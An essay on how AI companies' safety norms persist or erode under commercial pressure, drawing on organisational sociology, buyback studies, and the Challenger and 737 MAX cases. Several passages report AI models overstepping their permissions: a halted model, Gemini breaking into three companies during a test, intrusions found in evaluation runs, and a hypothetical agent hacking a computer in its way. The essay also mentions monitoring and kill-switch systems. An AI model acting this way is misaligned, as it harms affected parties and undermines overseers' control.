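# How safety norms persist or erode inside AI companies under commercial pressure

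## Safety norms, routines and commercial pressure in an AI company

AI labs are companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best known. Several of them say publicly that their technology could do great harm and that they take special care with it, but all of them compete with one another. In its Charter, a published statement of its principles, OpenAI worried about late-stage development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes that passage and points out that these are private companies with an incentive to beat their competitors and gain market share. Whether the care survives the competition depends a good deal on how people inside a company deal with one another,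 which sociologists and economists were studying in other industries long before AI labs existed.

### Norms, routines, identity and symbols

A safety norm is a shared expectation among an organisation's members about what they must or must not do for the sake of safety, which they enforce through approval and disapproval. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a model named GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its own researchers voiced safety concerns. The company spoke of weighing the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour. The norm in this case is roughly that the company does not release a model that oversteps its permissions. The researchers' objections are better evidence of this norm than the halt is, because a company can halt a product for many reasons, but people seldom object openly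 to something that nobody around them considers wrong.

A norm differs from a habit or a private conviction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) draws on the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, who argues that people prefer to follow a norm only if they expect others to follow it and believe that others think it right. A group can therefore lack a norm even when every member holds the conviction behind it. In one study that the encyclopedia cites, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Similarly, a launch could go ahead even though every engineer would support another month of testing, because each thinks the others would not. This dependence on expectations may also explain why established norms sometimes collapse abruptly, which scholars still understand poorly,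 and why norms are harder to change deliberately than laws or written rules. A chief executive can amend a policy faster than they can change what staff expect of each other.

The standard definition of a routine, given in Michigan State University's *Organizational Routines*, is a repetitive, recognisable pattern of interdependent actions that several people carry out. OpenAI's monitoring of its own systems is an example, because people must repeatedly watch the systems, judge alarms and act on them. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. Inc. Russia reported that by November OpenAI also had a system named Control Room, which lets it track the computing jobs that models run inside the company and stop them quickly.

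A written procedure is only one part of a safety routine. *Dynamics of Organizational Routines* (Feldman, D'Adderio and Salvato, 2014) classes written rules with equipment as the material side of a routine, separate from the specific actions that people take at specific times. Two older ideas explain why it matters that people keep performing those actions. *What Is Routine Dynamics?* (Feldman, Pentland and colleagues, 2021) traces both to the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter. The first is that organisations "remember by doing", which suggests that a lab that stops running a test will soon lose the skill of running it. The second is that a routine is a truce between people whose interests diverge. In a lab, some people want to ship on the promised date and others want another week of testing, and a fixed sequence of checks spares them from arguing about it before every release.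 If managers skip the checks once, the argument reopens, and those who want to ship can point to the deadline.

A company has a safety identity when its members share a sense of who they are that includes being careful about danger. Anthropic presented itself to investors in this way in its 2026 prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. It claimed a "different approach from that of a typical company", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Companies write prospectuses for outsiders, so the phrase is better evidence of the identity Anthropic claims than of what its staff believe.

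Identity is also much less specific than a norm, so one identity can support opposite decisions. "We are the careful ones" is a reason to stop a risky training run, but equally a reason to continue so that somebody less careful does not get there first. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, allowed for both in an essay quoted in Ortutay's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). He argued that the industry should slow down but not stop, because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

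A symbolic commitment is a statement, title, oath or document that expresses a norm and takes little money or effort to make or maintain. One example is Anthropic's published commitment to "developing AI responsibly and transparently", which appears in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of twelve companies' policies. The statement may be sincere, but a company that did not mean it could publish the same words just as easily. The assessment also records Anthropic's promise of mandatory periodic training in information security. That training would be a routine, because it takes up staff hours each time it is held.

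Both examples come from discussions of safety frameworks, the policies in which labs publish which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Publishing a framework costs little, but the tests and safeguards it calls for can be expensive. A framework therefore begins as a symbolic commitment and becomes part of a costly routine only when people carry it out.

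### Where the pressure comes from

Commercial pressure consists of the rewards for speed and the penalties for delay. Its most visible source is rivals' releases. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei called a six-week delay substantial in an industry where only a few months often separate the leading American labs. Customers are another source, because they can switch to whichever model is currently better. Inc. Russia, summarising an investigation by the news site Axios, reports that a lab that holds a model back risks losing customers and its technical lead.

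Investors are another source of commercial pressure. A 2024 newsletter essay, Interconnects' *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, argued that labs could raise the money for their next models only by looking normal to traditional investors, and that this was pushing their safety testing towards that of ordinary technology companies, without any change in what staff believed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that many labs were start-ups spending far more than they earned, so their managers worried about survival as well as winning. At least one lab no longer fits that description, since the commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's 2026 prospectus as that of a profitable business. Even so, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that slower growth could leave it short of cash, because many of its infrastructure costs are fixed while its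 revenue depends on how much customers use its models, according to NDTV Profit's summary of the filing, *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

Labs also compete for staff. Ever larger pay packages increase the money a lab must find, which adds to the commercial pressure. But Wiblin, in the openly campaigning piece *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that companies fear their employees deciding that they work for the bad guys, because that would make it harder to keep and hire the people they need. If he is right, neglecting safety makes it harder for a lab to compete for staff.

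Inside the company, commercial pressure takes the form of a schedule. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which applies research on industrial disasters to AI, says that when problems cause delays, organisations often cut safety margins to make up the lost time. Kroll, Smart and colleagues expect this to take forms in AI development such as staff targets that reward releases and growth, and safety reviews without the power of veto.

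### Persistence

A safety norm persists when it still changes what a company does in cases where following it means giving up some profit. These cases matter because a company with the norm and a company without it will behave alike when caution is also the profitable choice.

Kroll and colleagues write that a junior pilot may have every permission to overrule a captain, but whether the override holds depends on the organisation having decided to take a short-term loss to avoid a larger catastrophe. Permission to raise a concern is much less useful if colleagues reargue each time whether the concern should count. As with the truce discussed earlier, the people who want caution do best when the company has settled the matter before it knows what the caution will cost.

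If a lab delays a model that was not ready anyway, the delay is, by the definition, evidence of neither persistence nor erosion, because the norm made no difference. Outsiders can rarely tell whether this is the case. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company would put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend). He said that no incident had prompted the decision. According to Mathur, Amodei said that training would move from November to January and that more than a hundred additional employees, some of them senior technical leaders, would move to safety projects. If Anthropic could have started in November, it followed the norm at a high commercial cost. If chips or code would have held the run up for four of the six weeks, the norm accounts for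 only the other two. Even the transfer of staff is ambiguous, because engineers are easiest to spare when the run they were hired for is not ready.

Still, the announcement has some value as evidence. A month earlier, thezvi had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety and would not slow down unless the whole industry did. A delay that no rival had agreed to match is evidence against the second claim, but only for as long as the delay was real. It is harder to tell why OpenAI halted its model. An AI agent that exceeds its instructions is both dangerous and a defective product that many customers would reject, so OpenAI might have held it back for either reason.

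When a lab drops a rule because a better test has replaced it, the norm behind the rule (do not release what you have not checked) may persist even though a safety commitment has disappeared from the document. The definition concerns the norm, which persists if the new test can still stop a release that the company wants. OpenAI's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework shows how hard this is to judge at the time. Constantin reports that the rewrite came after a model named Astra had neared the framework's critical threshold for cyber capabilities. OpenAI could have revised the rules at that point because it had learned something or because it found them inconvenient. The expensive monitoring that came with the rewrite favours the first explanation, but a firm verdict has to wait until the new rules forbid something that OpenAI would like to do.

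The remaining case is a rule that a lab keeps because customers pay for it. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that failing to manage AI safety risks could damage its brand, business and results. Where that is so, keeping the rule costs the lab nothing on balance, and an observer learns nothing about the norm from seeing it kept. The rule may still protect people, but it will last only as long as customers care and cover only the harms they care about, which may not include harms to bystanders. Chakravorti (2026) complains in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing contains a great deal about risks to shareholders and little about risks to everybody else.

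This third case shows a limit of the definition. A lab that had arranged its business so that caution was always profitable would never show persistence, although it might be the safest of all. Persistence measures how much commercial pressure a norm can withstand, and a company can be safe for a while without putting its norms under that pressure. Stated motives don't help much either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites evidence that people who give blood or return a lost wallet often play down their altruism and give a selfish reason. A manager who defends a safety review as good for business may also be playing down an altruistic motive.

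### How norms fail, and how anyone would know

A norm can fail in four ways:

- The company rewrites the rule, so that it allows what it used to forbid.
- The rule stands but people do not follow it, a gap that sociologists call decoupling when it lasts.
- The accepted standard loosens by steps too small for anyone to notice, as it did at NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.
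- The words stay and their meaning changes, as when "risk" comes to mean risk to the company's reputation.

A change to a safety norm reliably leaves a public trace only when the company rewrites a rule, and even then the new text doesn't show whether the company eroded the norm or learned something. Finding out the rest requires evidence about what happens inside the company, and every kind of such evidence is biased in some way.

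Incident reports come mostly from the companies themselves. KTVU reports that Google disclosed in September 2026, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test the previous May. Anthropic found three intrusions by its models after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs. It would have had no such findings to report without that review, so a longer list of incidents may indicate a more careful lab.

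Former employees can describe things that no company would publish, but they are a self-selected group. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) covers the researchers who worked on safeguards and publicly quit OpenAI and Anthropic within days of each other in February 2026. The public heard from people who were alarmed enough to leave and willing to talk about it, while contented colleagues had no reason to speak. Some alarmed employees may have been unable to speak, since OpenAI had bound departing staff with strict non-disparagement contracts, as Interconnects pointed out in 2024. Public accounts are therefore biased both towards and against alarm, and nobody knows which bias is stronger. Anonymous accounts from current staff avoid part of this problem. Axios drew on more than two dozen sources for its November report on doubts within OpenAI and Anthropic, but readers cannot check what such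 sources describe because the models in question are unreleased.

Court filings can reveal internal messages that the writers never meant to be public, and witnesses may have to answer under oath. But these records exist only where somebody sued, and each side picks the passages that help it win.

Studies of other industries are the richest source on how organisations behave under pressure, but their selection bias is easy to forget. Kroll and colleagues draw their lessons largely from disasters, including Challenger, Chernobyl and the Boeing 737 MAX, which researchers study because they were disasters. Haste and commercial or political pressure recur in these cases, but they may have been just as common in plants and programmes that avoided disaster, so disasters alone cannot show how often pressure leads to harm. The paper also draws on research into "high-reliability organisations", which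 maintain strong safety records despite using components they know to be unreliable. This research helps, but scholars chose those organisations for their success, so it has the opposite bias.

Published policies are the easiest evidence to obtain and compare, but companies write them about themselves, so a grade assesses only what the company wrote. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives eight of its twelve companies 10% or less for risk culture. Google DeepMind also gets 10% for leadership commitment, but its framework notes that it complements Google's other safety practices, so the low mark may reflect Google's choice to document those practices elsewhere. Anthropic gets 50% for leadership commitment, based on its statement about developing AI responsibly, and 50% for risk culture, based on its mandatory security training, though neither mark depends on whether staff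 attended the training.

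## Decoupling of written rules from practice

When a company's conduct doesn't match its written policy, the reason is sometimes hypocrisy. Sociologists have another explanation, in which the mismatch helps the organisation survive and nobody has to lie. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) is the classic account.

Meyer and Rowan argue that people in modern societies share ideas about which departments, professions and procedures a proper organisation has. They call these ideas myths, meaning that people take them for granted whether or not they work. An organisation that adopts the expected structures looks responsible, attracts money and support more easily, and can defend itself against charges of negligence. In one of their examples, organisations added safety programmes and specialists to run them as laws and professions grew up around safety and pollution. A lab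 that publishes a safety framework today may do so partly for the same reason.

The expected structures then interfere with the work. Outside rules are general and may not suit a particular case. A standard medical treatment may make little sense for the patient at hand, and federal safety inspectors may cause intolerable delays. Different outsiders also expect different things, which leaves an organisation with conflicting structures. If it refused the expected structures, it would lose support. Admitting that its rules don't fit its work would discredit the rules, and promising reform would discredit its current structure.

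A more stable solution is for an organization to keep both the rules and the work but avoid comparing them. Managers delegate to professionals and don't look too closely. Goals become vague, and data on results are no longer visible. Hospitals, in Meyer and Rowan's example, aim to treat patients rather than cure them. Inspection becomes a formality, because a real inspection would publicly reveal that the work doesn't match the rules. People inside assume that their colleagues are doing their jobs properly, and outsiders such as trustees and accrediting agencies accept credentials without questioning them. Meyer and Rowan insist that this confidence is "in no way fraudulent", since people who believe in the structure often work hard behind the scenes to get good results.

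This argument applies best where outsiders find it hard to judge the product. Customers and governments can judge the quality of a car more easily than the quality of a high-school graduate's education. AI models fall in between. A customer can find out in an afternoon whether a model writes good code, but cannot easily find out how it would behave in a rare emergency or how well the lab protects it from theft. By Meyer and Rowan's reasoning, we would expect a lab to check more closely whether its methods produce capable models than whether its safety procedures produce safe ones. This is only a prediction, as their paper offers propositions for others to test. They also developed the idea from qualitative work on schools, which face much less competition than AI labs do.

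### Following a rule to no purpose

A lab can also do exactly what its policy says and be no safer for it. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this means–ends decoupling, because the policy is carried out but does not serve its purpose. They distinguish it from policy–practice decoupling, in which an organisation does not carry out its policy. They argue that means–ends decoupling has become the more common and more consequential of the two, as outsiders increasingly press organisations to do what they say.

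Promising a test and never running it is an example of policy–practice decoupling. In voluntary commitments to the White House that began in 2023, AI companies promised to red-team their models, which means attacking them deliberately to find dangerous behaviour. They promised to cover every risk on a list that included biological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks and models' control of physical or other systems. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found public evidence of red-teaming for the whole list from only two of the 16 signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the other 14 may have run the tests without publishing them, so the finding points to a possible gap but does not prove one. OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge of computing power to its Superalignment team is a clearer case, though it concerned resources rather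 than a test.

Decoupling can occur between means and ends, when a lab runs every test it promised but the tests provide little evidence about the danger they are meant to detect. For example, before each release, staff might ask the model thousands of times for help with a cyber attack and confirm that it refuses. But the real danger may be that the model, working alone for hours on a permitted task, breaks into a computer that stands in its way. In that case, the refusals reveal very little about the danger, however carefully the staff recorded them.

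One of the White House commitments shows how this can happen. Companies promised to establish or join a forum for sharing safety information, and all 16 met that commitment by belonging to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, which a government agency had set up. But Wang and colleagues could not tell whether members shared information about risks there. They credited only seven companies with belonging to a forum whose members did share it, mostly because of their membership in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association.

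The two kinds of decoupling need different remedies, and a remedy for one can worsen the other. Checking whether a lab ran a test is much easier than checking whether the test measures the danger, so pressure to pass inspections favours tests that are easy to run and document. Bromley and Powell expect organisations in this position to grow more complicated, reform themselves constantly and divert resources from their main goals. A lab that does not know which tests work may often rewrite its safety framework even if it does not want looser rules.

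### Share buybacks that never happened

Meyer and Rowan do not explain why one company keeps its word when another, facing the same expectations, does not. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) studies this question through share buybacks, in which a company uses its cash to buy its own shares. Investors usually welcome the announcement of a buyback because it suggests that managers are confident, and because the buyback would keep them from spending the money on empire-building. But a buyback plan sets the number of shares the company may buy without setting a date, so executives can win investors' approval without spending the cash.

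Westphal and Zajac studied 412 large and medium-sized American companies, which adopted 544 buyback plans between September 1986 and December 1990, compared with 148 in the previous five years. For each year they divided the number of shares that a company bought by the number available for purchase under its plan. They then related this fraction to the chief executive's power over the board, which they measured with an index of four things:

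- how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors
- what share of the directors had joined after the chief executive took office
- whether the chief executive also chaired the board
- how much of the company's stock the directors owned

Companies were more likely to leave plans unexecuted when top executives had power over the board. They were also more likely to do so when their leaders had reason to know they could get away with it, because the company had left earlier plans unexecuted or its directors had ties to companies that had. In earlier research on executive incentive plans, which were supposed to align managers' pay with shareholders' interests, Westphal and Zajac had found that companies granted no shares under 54% of the plans. Stock prices still responded favourably to the unused plans.

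In a study of more than 7,600 share buyback programmes from 1980 to 2000, reported by the Illinois News Bureau, companies showing signs of financial distress were less likely to follow through. They may never have intended to buy the shares, or they may have intended to and then run short of money. When a lab promises computing power to a safety team and then needs it for a product, it is similarly unclear whether the lab meant to keep its promise.

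Disclosure seems to reduce decoupling. From January 2004, American regulators required companies to report their buybacks for each quarter. *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure* (2007) tracked the 365 programmes announced in 2004 and found that companies had become more likely to complete them. Other conditions may also have changed, so the comparison can't isolate the rule's effect, but the result fits Meyer and Rowan's claim that decoupling lasts because nobody inspects.

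A safety framework resembles a buyback plan in that it pleases outsiders and restricts what executives can do with the company's resources. A chief executive who dominates the board is therefore a warning sign in both cases. But anyone with the records can count repurchased shares, whereas most safety promises have no comparable measure, so even honest quarterly reports would show less about whether a lab kept them. A company that announces that it *may* buy shares also breaks no promise if it buys none, and a safety policy full of "may" and "where appropriate" similarly leaves a lab free not to act.

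### When a ceremony becomes real

Gaps between policy and practice can also close from inside. András Tilcsik's *From Ritual to Reality* (2010) describes a government agency in a post-Communist country that adopted a policy largely for show. The policy conflicted with decision-makers' beliefs, and they kept it separate from their real work. Over time, the agency hired people who believed in the policy, and it began to follow the policy in practice, a change sociologists call recoupling.

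Something similar could happen in an AI lab. A lab that wants a credible safety policy, even purely for appearances, has to hire people who can write it and run the tests, and people with those skills often care about the result. If they later gain the authority to decide which models are released, the lab may start to follow a policy it adopted for show. Hiring them would not be enough on its own, because Westphal and Zajac's results also suggest that whether a policy takes effect depends on who has power, and a safety specialist who only gives advice has little.

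Tilcsik's case is the best reason in this literature not to dismiss symbolic commitments. But it covers a single government agency, which does not lose customers to a rival while its staff are changing. A lab under commercial pressure may also be hiring far more people to build and sell products than to make them safe, in which case the change in staff would work against the safety policy.

### Commitments to the White House

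The study by Wang and colleagues is the most systematic evidence on the gap between AI companies' promises and their conduct. Seven companies signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023, eight more signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Nobody set up a way to monitor compliance.

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company conducts external red-teaming or has a programme for detecting insider threats. They looked for evidence in what each company had published up to the end of 2024, excluding leaks and press reports. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team resolved the rest through discussion.

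The average score was 53%, and scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero in this area. The paper's abstract gives the average for weight security as 17% and its results section gives 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits the individual company scores in the paper.

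A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence that a company kept its promise. It does not mean that the company broke it, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish what they did. Silence is a particularly poor sign of breach for weight security, since describing defences in detail would help attackers. Some of the zeros also belong to companies that largely do not develop models and may have had few weights to protect.

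The scoring was generous in other places. Companies that made no audio or image models got full marks on the commitment to label AI-generated audio and images because they had nothing to label. Wang and colleagues also gave points for constructive steps even when a company did other things that worked against them. Meta, for example, got credit for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The average could therefore overstate or understate compliance, and nobody can tell which from public documents. A high score also doesn't show that the commitments changed anything, since a company might have done the same things without signing.

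One indicator bears on who has power inside a company. The signatories committed to "empowering trust and safety teams", and the researchers looked for a named team with adequate resources or the authority to address risks. Only Google and Inflection passed, while OpenAI failed despite having the highest overall score.

The pattern across companies is weak evidence about the effect of commercial pressure. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which include the labs competing hardest against one another, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. If competition by itself caused companies to neglect their promises, the members would be expected to score lower. But the members also include some of the world's richest companies, and they may have more staff to write reports and more reason to publish them, so their higher scores could reflect better documentation rather than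 better conduct.

### Ethics washing and ethics suppression

Critics of the technology industry often explain the gap between words and conduct as ethics washing. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) defines this as adopting the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulation that would require real concessions. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) emphasizes reputation, describing ethics as an asset for the company's image instead of a binding constraint, while product plans and release cycles shape decisions. The charge of ethics washing goes further than Meyer and Rowan's account of decoupling because it implies that someone is using the language for advantage, so critics need evidence of that purpose as well as of the gap.

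Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, proposes the term "ethics suppression" for companies whose ethical oversight formally exists but has little effect on decisions. This can occur without anyone silencing objectors. The term describes what happens to objections inside a company, whereas ethics washing describes what the company shows to outsiders. A company could sincerely set up a review board and still suppress ethics in this sense if competition later left the board without time or authority.

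Frimpong lists five mechanisms:

- **Reduced escalation capacity:** reviewers can advise but have no power to challenge or change a decision.
- **Temporal compression:** shorter development cycles leave less time for safety checks and discussion, so reviews become procedural.
- **Strategic prioritisation:** commercial incentives put speed and technical leadership ahead of ethical concerns.
- **Organisational fragmentation:** engineering, legal, policy, security and product teams share responsibility, and it becomes unclear who is accountable.
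- **Institutional visibility without operational authority:** the company displays its ethical commitments publicly, but they carry little weight in its decisions.

The first two explanations are the most useful because a researcher with access could check whether reviewers can stop a launch and easily count the days they get for a review. The last explanation, visibility without authority, is close to a restatement of the definition. If ethics suppression means that oversight exists formally but has little effect, visibility without authority can't explain why it happens.

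To support the concept, Frimpong compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, using company documents, public statements, journalism and academic work. At Google, he found oversight spread across several units, which made ethics more visible but diluted the authority to settle disputes. He concluded that ethics had more visibility than authority in all four companies and that competition increased the strain.

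Public documents can prove very little of this. They record that a company had a review process and that some employees complained about it, but rarely what the reviewers said about a particular launch or whether anybody changed the plan in response. Frimpong acknowledges that he had no interviews or internal records and that he coded the material alone. His choice of cases has the same selection bias as studies of industrial disasters, because he picked companies that both faced strong competition and had documented controversies over governance, with no company under weak pressure for comparison. He found less visible evidence of conflict at Microsoft but still treats the company as an illustration of the risk because it too was under pressure to deploy quickly.

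The word "suppression" also implies that oversight once had influence and lost it, whereas Meyer and Rowan's theory allows for a review board that never had any. Distinguishing the two cases would require a record of the board's objections over several years and how managers responded to each. The record would support Frimpong's account if objections once delayed launches but stopped doing so as competition grew. If they never delayed a launch, the board had no influence for competition to weaken.

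## Gradual drift towards unsafe practice

An organisation can inspect its work honestly and record what it finds, yet still become less safe if each inspection leads people to accept slightly worse results than before. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this process the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 book on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. In *NASA Revisited* (2006), Vaughan explained that NASA accepted one anomaly in the shuttle's seals and then larger ones, until it treated flying with damaged seals as normal.

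### How NASA came to accept burned seals

The Space Shuttle's booster rockets were made of steel segments, with a pair of rubber O-rings in each joint to keep the hot gas in. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) found that neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had expected the gas to touch the rings. On the second flight, in November 1981, the gas eroded one ring by 0.053 inches. Nobody raised the damage at the reviews before the next flight.

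After more damage in February 1984, Thiokol relied on a calculation that the gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring. In a laboratory test, a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed. NASA treated this margin of about 5% as a reason to fly and approved the next launch at its most senior review, accepting that some erosion might occur.

In January 1985 a shuttle took off with its seals at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch until then. Soot got past a primary seal and heat reached the backup seal. In an 18-page analysis, Thiokol warned that cold made such leaks more likely but concluded that the condition was acceptable. For NASA's top-level review, managers cut the analysis to a one-page chart, left out temperature, and cited the 1984 approval as support. They also relied on the backup seal, although NASA had officially decided in 1982 that it could not count on that seal.

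On a flight that April, a primary ring lost 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum, and never sealed. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, responded with a launch constraint, which meant that no shuttle should fly until engineers had solved the problem or given good reason to think it would not recur. He then waived it for six launches in a row.

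On the evening before Challenger's last launch, forecasters expected temperatures in the twenties Fahrenheit. Thiokol's engineers recommended against flying with seals colder than 53°F because they had no experience below that temperature. According to testimony to the Presidential Commission, a senior Marshall engineer said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against it. Thiokol's managers conferred privately for half an hour. One of them asked Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to put on his management hat, and the company then recommended launching.

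Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to show that it was ready to fly, but that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Nobody could have met that standard, even with the evidence from the launch itself. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that five of the seals held on the fatal flight, so a proof that the cold would make them all fail would have been wrong. If engineers must prove that a failure will happen in order to delay a launch, they cannot stop one that will only probably fail.

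### Sincere belief, empty procedure and deliberate risk

In Meyer and Rowan's account of decoupling, an organisation keeps its rules separate from its work and avoids comparing the two. NASA's engineers, by contrast, compared them before almost every flight, and concluded that the seals were acceptable because the meaning of "acceptable" had changed. Vaughan told Times Higher Education in *Risk in the rules* that behaviour outsiders see as deviant can become normal to insiders.

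The testimony of Roger Boisjoly, one of the two Thiokol engineers who argued hardest against the launch, supports her. He told the commission that he had been comfortable continuing to fly as long as conditions stayed within earlier experience. Even he had accepted burned seals, and he objected to the cold because it was new. Apparent success made the burned seals easier to accept. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* recounts that engineers added heat-resistant putty to the joints and that the fixes seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back.

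One of NASA's safety checks made the damage more frequent. To confirm that the rings sealed, technicians forced air into the joints, which blew holes in the putty and let jets of hot gas reach the rings during flight. In the first nine flights, inspectors found only one damaged ring in the joints between segments. After NASA raised the test pressure, they found damage on more than half of the missions. Engineers knew about this effect but kept the higher pressure because it made the check more reliable.

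Some of the evidence fits Vaughan's account less well. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, reports the commission's harsher conclusion that managers knew or should have known that the joints were hazardous and failed to tell senior officials. In December 1985 Thiokol also asked NASA to mark the seal problem as closed, although its engineers were still looking for a solution. When the commission asked the engineer who wrote the request why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." The request is a clear example of decoupling. Drift explains why managers thought the seals were safe enough, but not why they wanted an unsolved problem marked as closed.

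Drift also differs from deliberate cost-cutting, in which managers know they are taking a risk and decide that the savings justify it. Cost did affect the shuttle, since NASA chose Thiokol largely for its low price even though its evaluators had ranked the company last of four on design. But Vaughan's explanation does not require anyone to have knowingly risked lives to save money in the years that followed. This difference matters for remedies because a fine may deter a manager who knowingly takes a risk, but will have much less effect on one who sincerely believes there is no serious risk.

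### Why the standard moves in one direction

Vaughan explains how people come to accept a lower standard. In 1997 the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen proposed a model of why standards tend to fall rather than rise. He pictured the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three limits, beyond which the work becomes too expensive for the organisation to survive, too laborious for its staff to keep up, or too dangerous. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier methods, and both pressures move the work towards the safety limit.

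People get quick feedback about cost and effort, but they may not discover where the safety limit is until they cross it. Rasmussen added that several layers of protection can make this worse, because breaching one has no immediate effect. The same could happen in an AI lab. If a team with ten days for testing once finishes in eight, the next schedule may allow eight, without anyone deciding that testing matters less. This can continue even if commercial pressure doesn't increase, as long as it is steadier than the pressure for safety.

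The Boeing 737 MAX is an example of this drift under commercial pressure. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Boeing's decision to modify an old airliner instead of designing a new one to compete with Airbus. Modification was quicker and cheaper, and it spared airlines expensive simulator training. But the plane's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software named MCAS that could push the nose down. Boeing first designed MCAS as a minor system for rare situations, then gave it more control over the plane and let it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable. Faulty sensor data caused MCAS to push down the noses of two aircraft, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019.

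Kroll and colleagues give a less innocent account of Boeing's conduct, writing that business pressure led the company to suppress many safety activities around the new system and that pilots did not learn of important differences from an earlier version. Barkett and colleagues also say that Boeing's engineers knew the risks and that the company's culture overrode them. This is hard to reconcile with their own definition of drift, in which decision-makers sincerely believe they are safe. The gradual expansion of MCAS looks like drift, but some of Boeing's conduct around it looks more like deliberate risk-taking.

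### What a run of successes can prove

Feynman compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, because NASA treated each safe flight with burned seals as a reason to worry less about the next one. The shuttle had flown safely 24 times before the Challenger disaster. If every flight has the same chance *p* of ending in disaster, and the flights are independent, the chance that all 24 are safe is (1 − *p*)^24. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 12%. By the usual 95% standard, the record before Challenger was therefore compatible with losing a shuttle on one flight in nine.

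With a 5% chance of disaster on each flight, NASA would still have had a 29% chance of completing all 24 shuttle flights before Challenger safely. A twenty-fifth safe flight would have lowered the 95% upper confidence limit on the risk per flight only from 11.7% to 11.3%. NASA would have needed about 300 safe flights in a row to bring that limit below 1%.

The absence of disaster is some evidence of safety, although Barkett and colleagues call it logically invalid to treat it that way. Twenty-four safe flights in a row are 2.7 times as likely at a 1% risk of disaster per flight as at a 5% risk, so NASA's record did favour the lower figure. NASA's mistake was to be much more confident than that record justified.

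The damaged seals were better evidence of the risk than the safe landings. By the commission's count, only three of the 20 flights with seals at 66°F or above had heat damage, but all four of the colder flights did. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four cold flights would be among the seven damaged ones would have been less than 0.5 per cent. The commission chose its dividing line after seeing the data, so this figure somewhat overstates the evidence, but the full record still showed a pattern. Managers missed it the night before the launch because they looked only at the temperatures of the damaged flights, without comparing them with the undamaged ones.

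The calculation also assumes that the next flight resembles the earlier ones, and Challenger's last flight did not, because its seals were colder, at about 31°F. Managers at both NASA and Boeing went further and relied on the record of a different machine. NASA justified its joint partly by the success of the Titan rocket, whose O-rings did not have to withstand the main force of the burning fuel. Kroll and colleagues report that Boeing offered regulators the record of a military tanker as sufficient evidence for MCAS, although the 737 MAX version worked differently in important ways.

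An AI lab that cites its earlier models' record as evidence of safety is relying on the record of different systems, since a new model is more like a new aircraft than another flight of the old one. Even if all the models were equally dangerous, ten uneventful releases would be consistent with a risk of up to 26% per release. If each model is more capable than the last, the record may be almost no evidence that the next one is safe. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a disaster doubles with each release and that the next release is certain to cause one. The previous model then had a 50% chance of causing a disaster, the one before it 25%, and so on. The chance that every earlier release went well would still be about 29% or more, however many there were, so no number of uneventful releases could rule out certain disaster at the next one.

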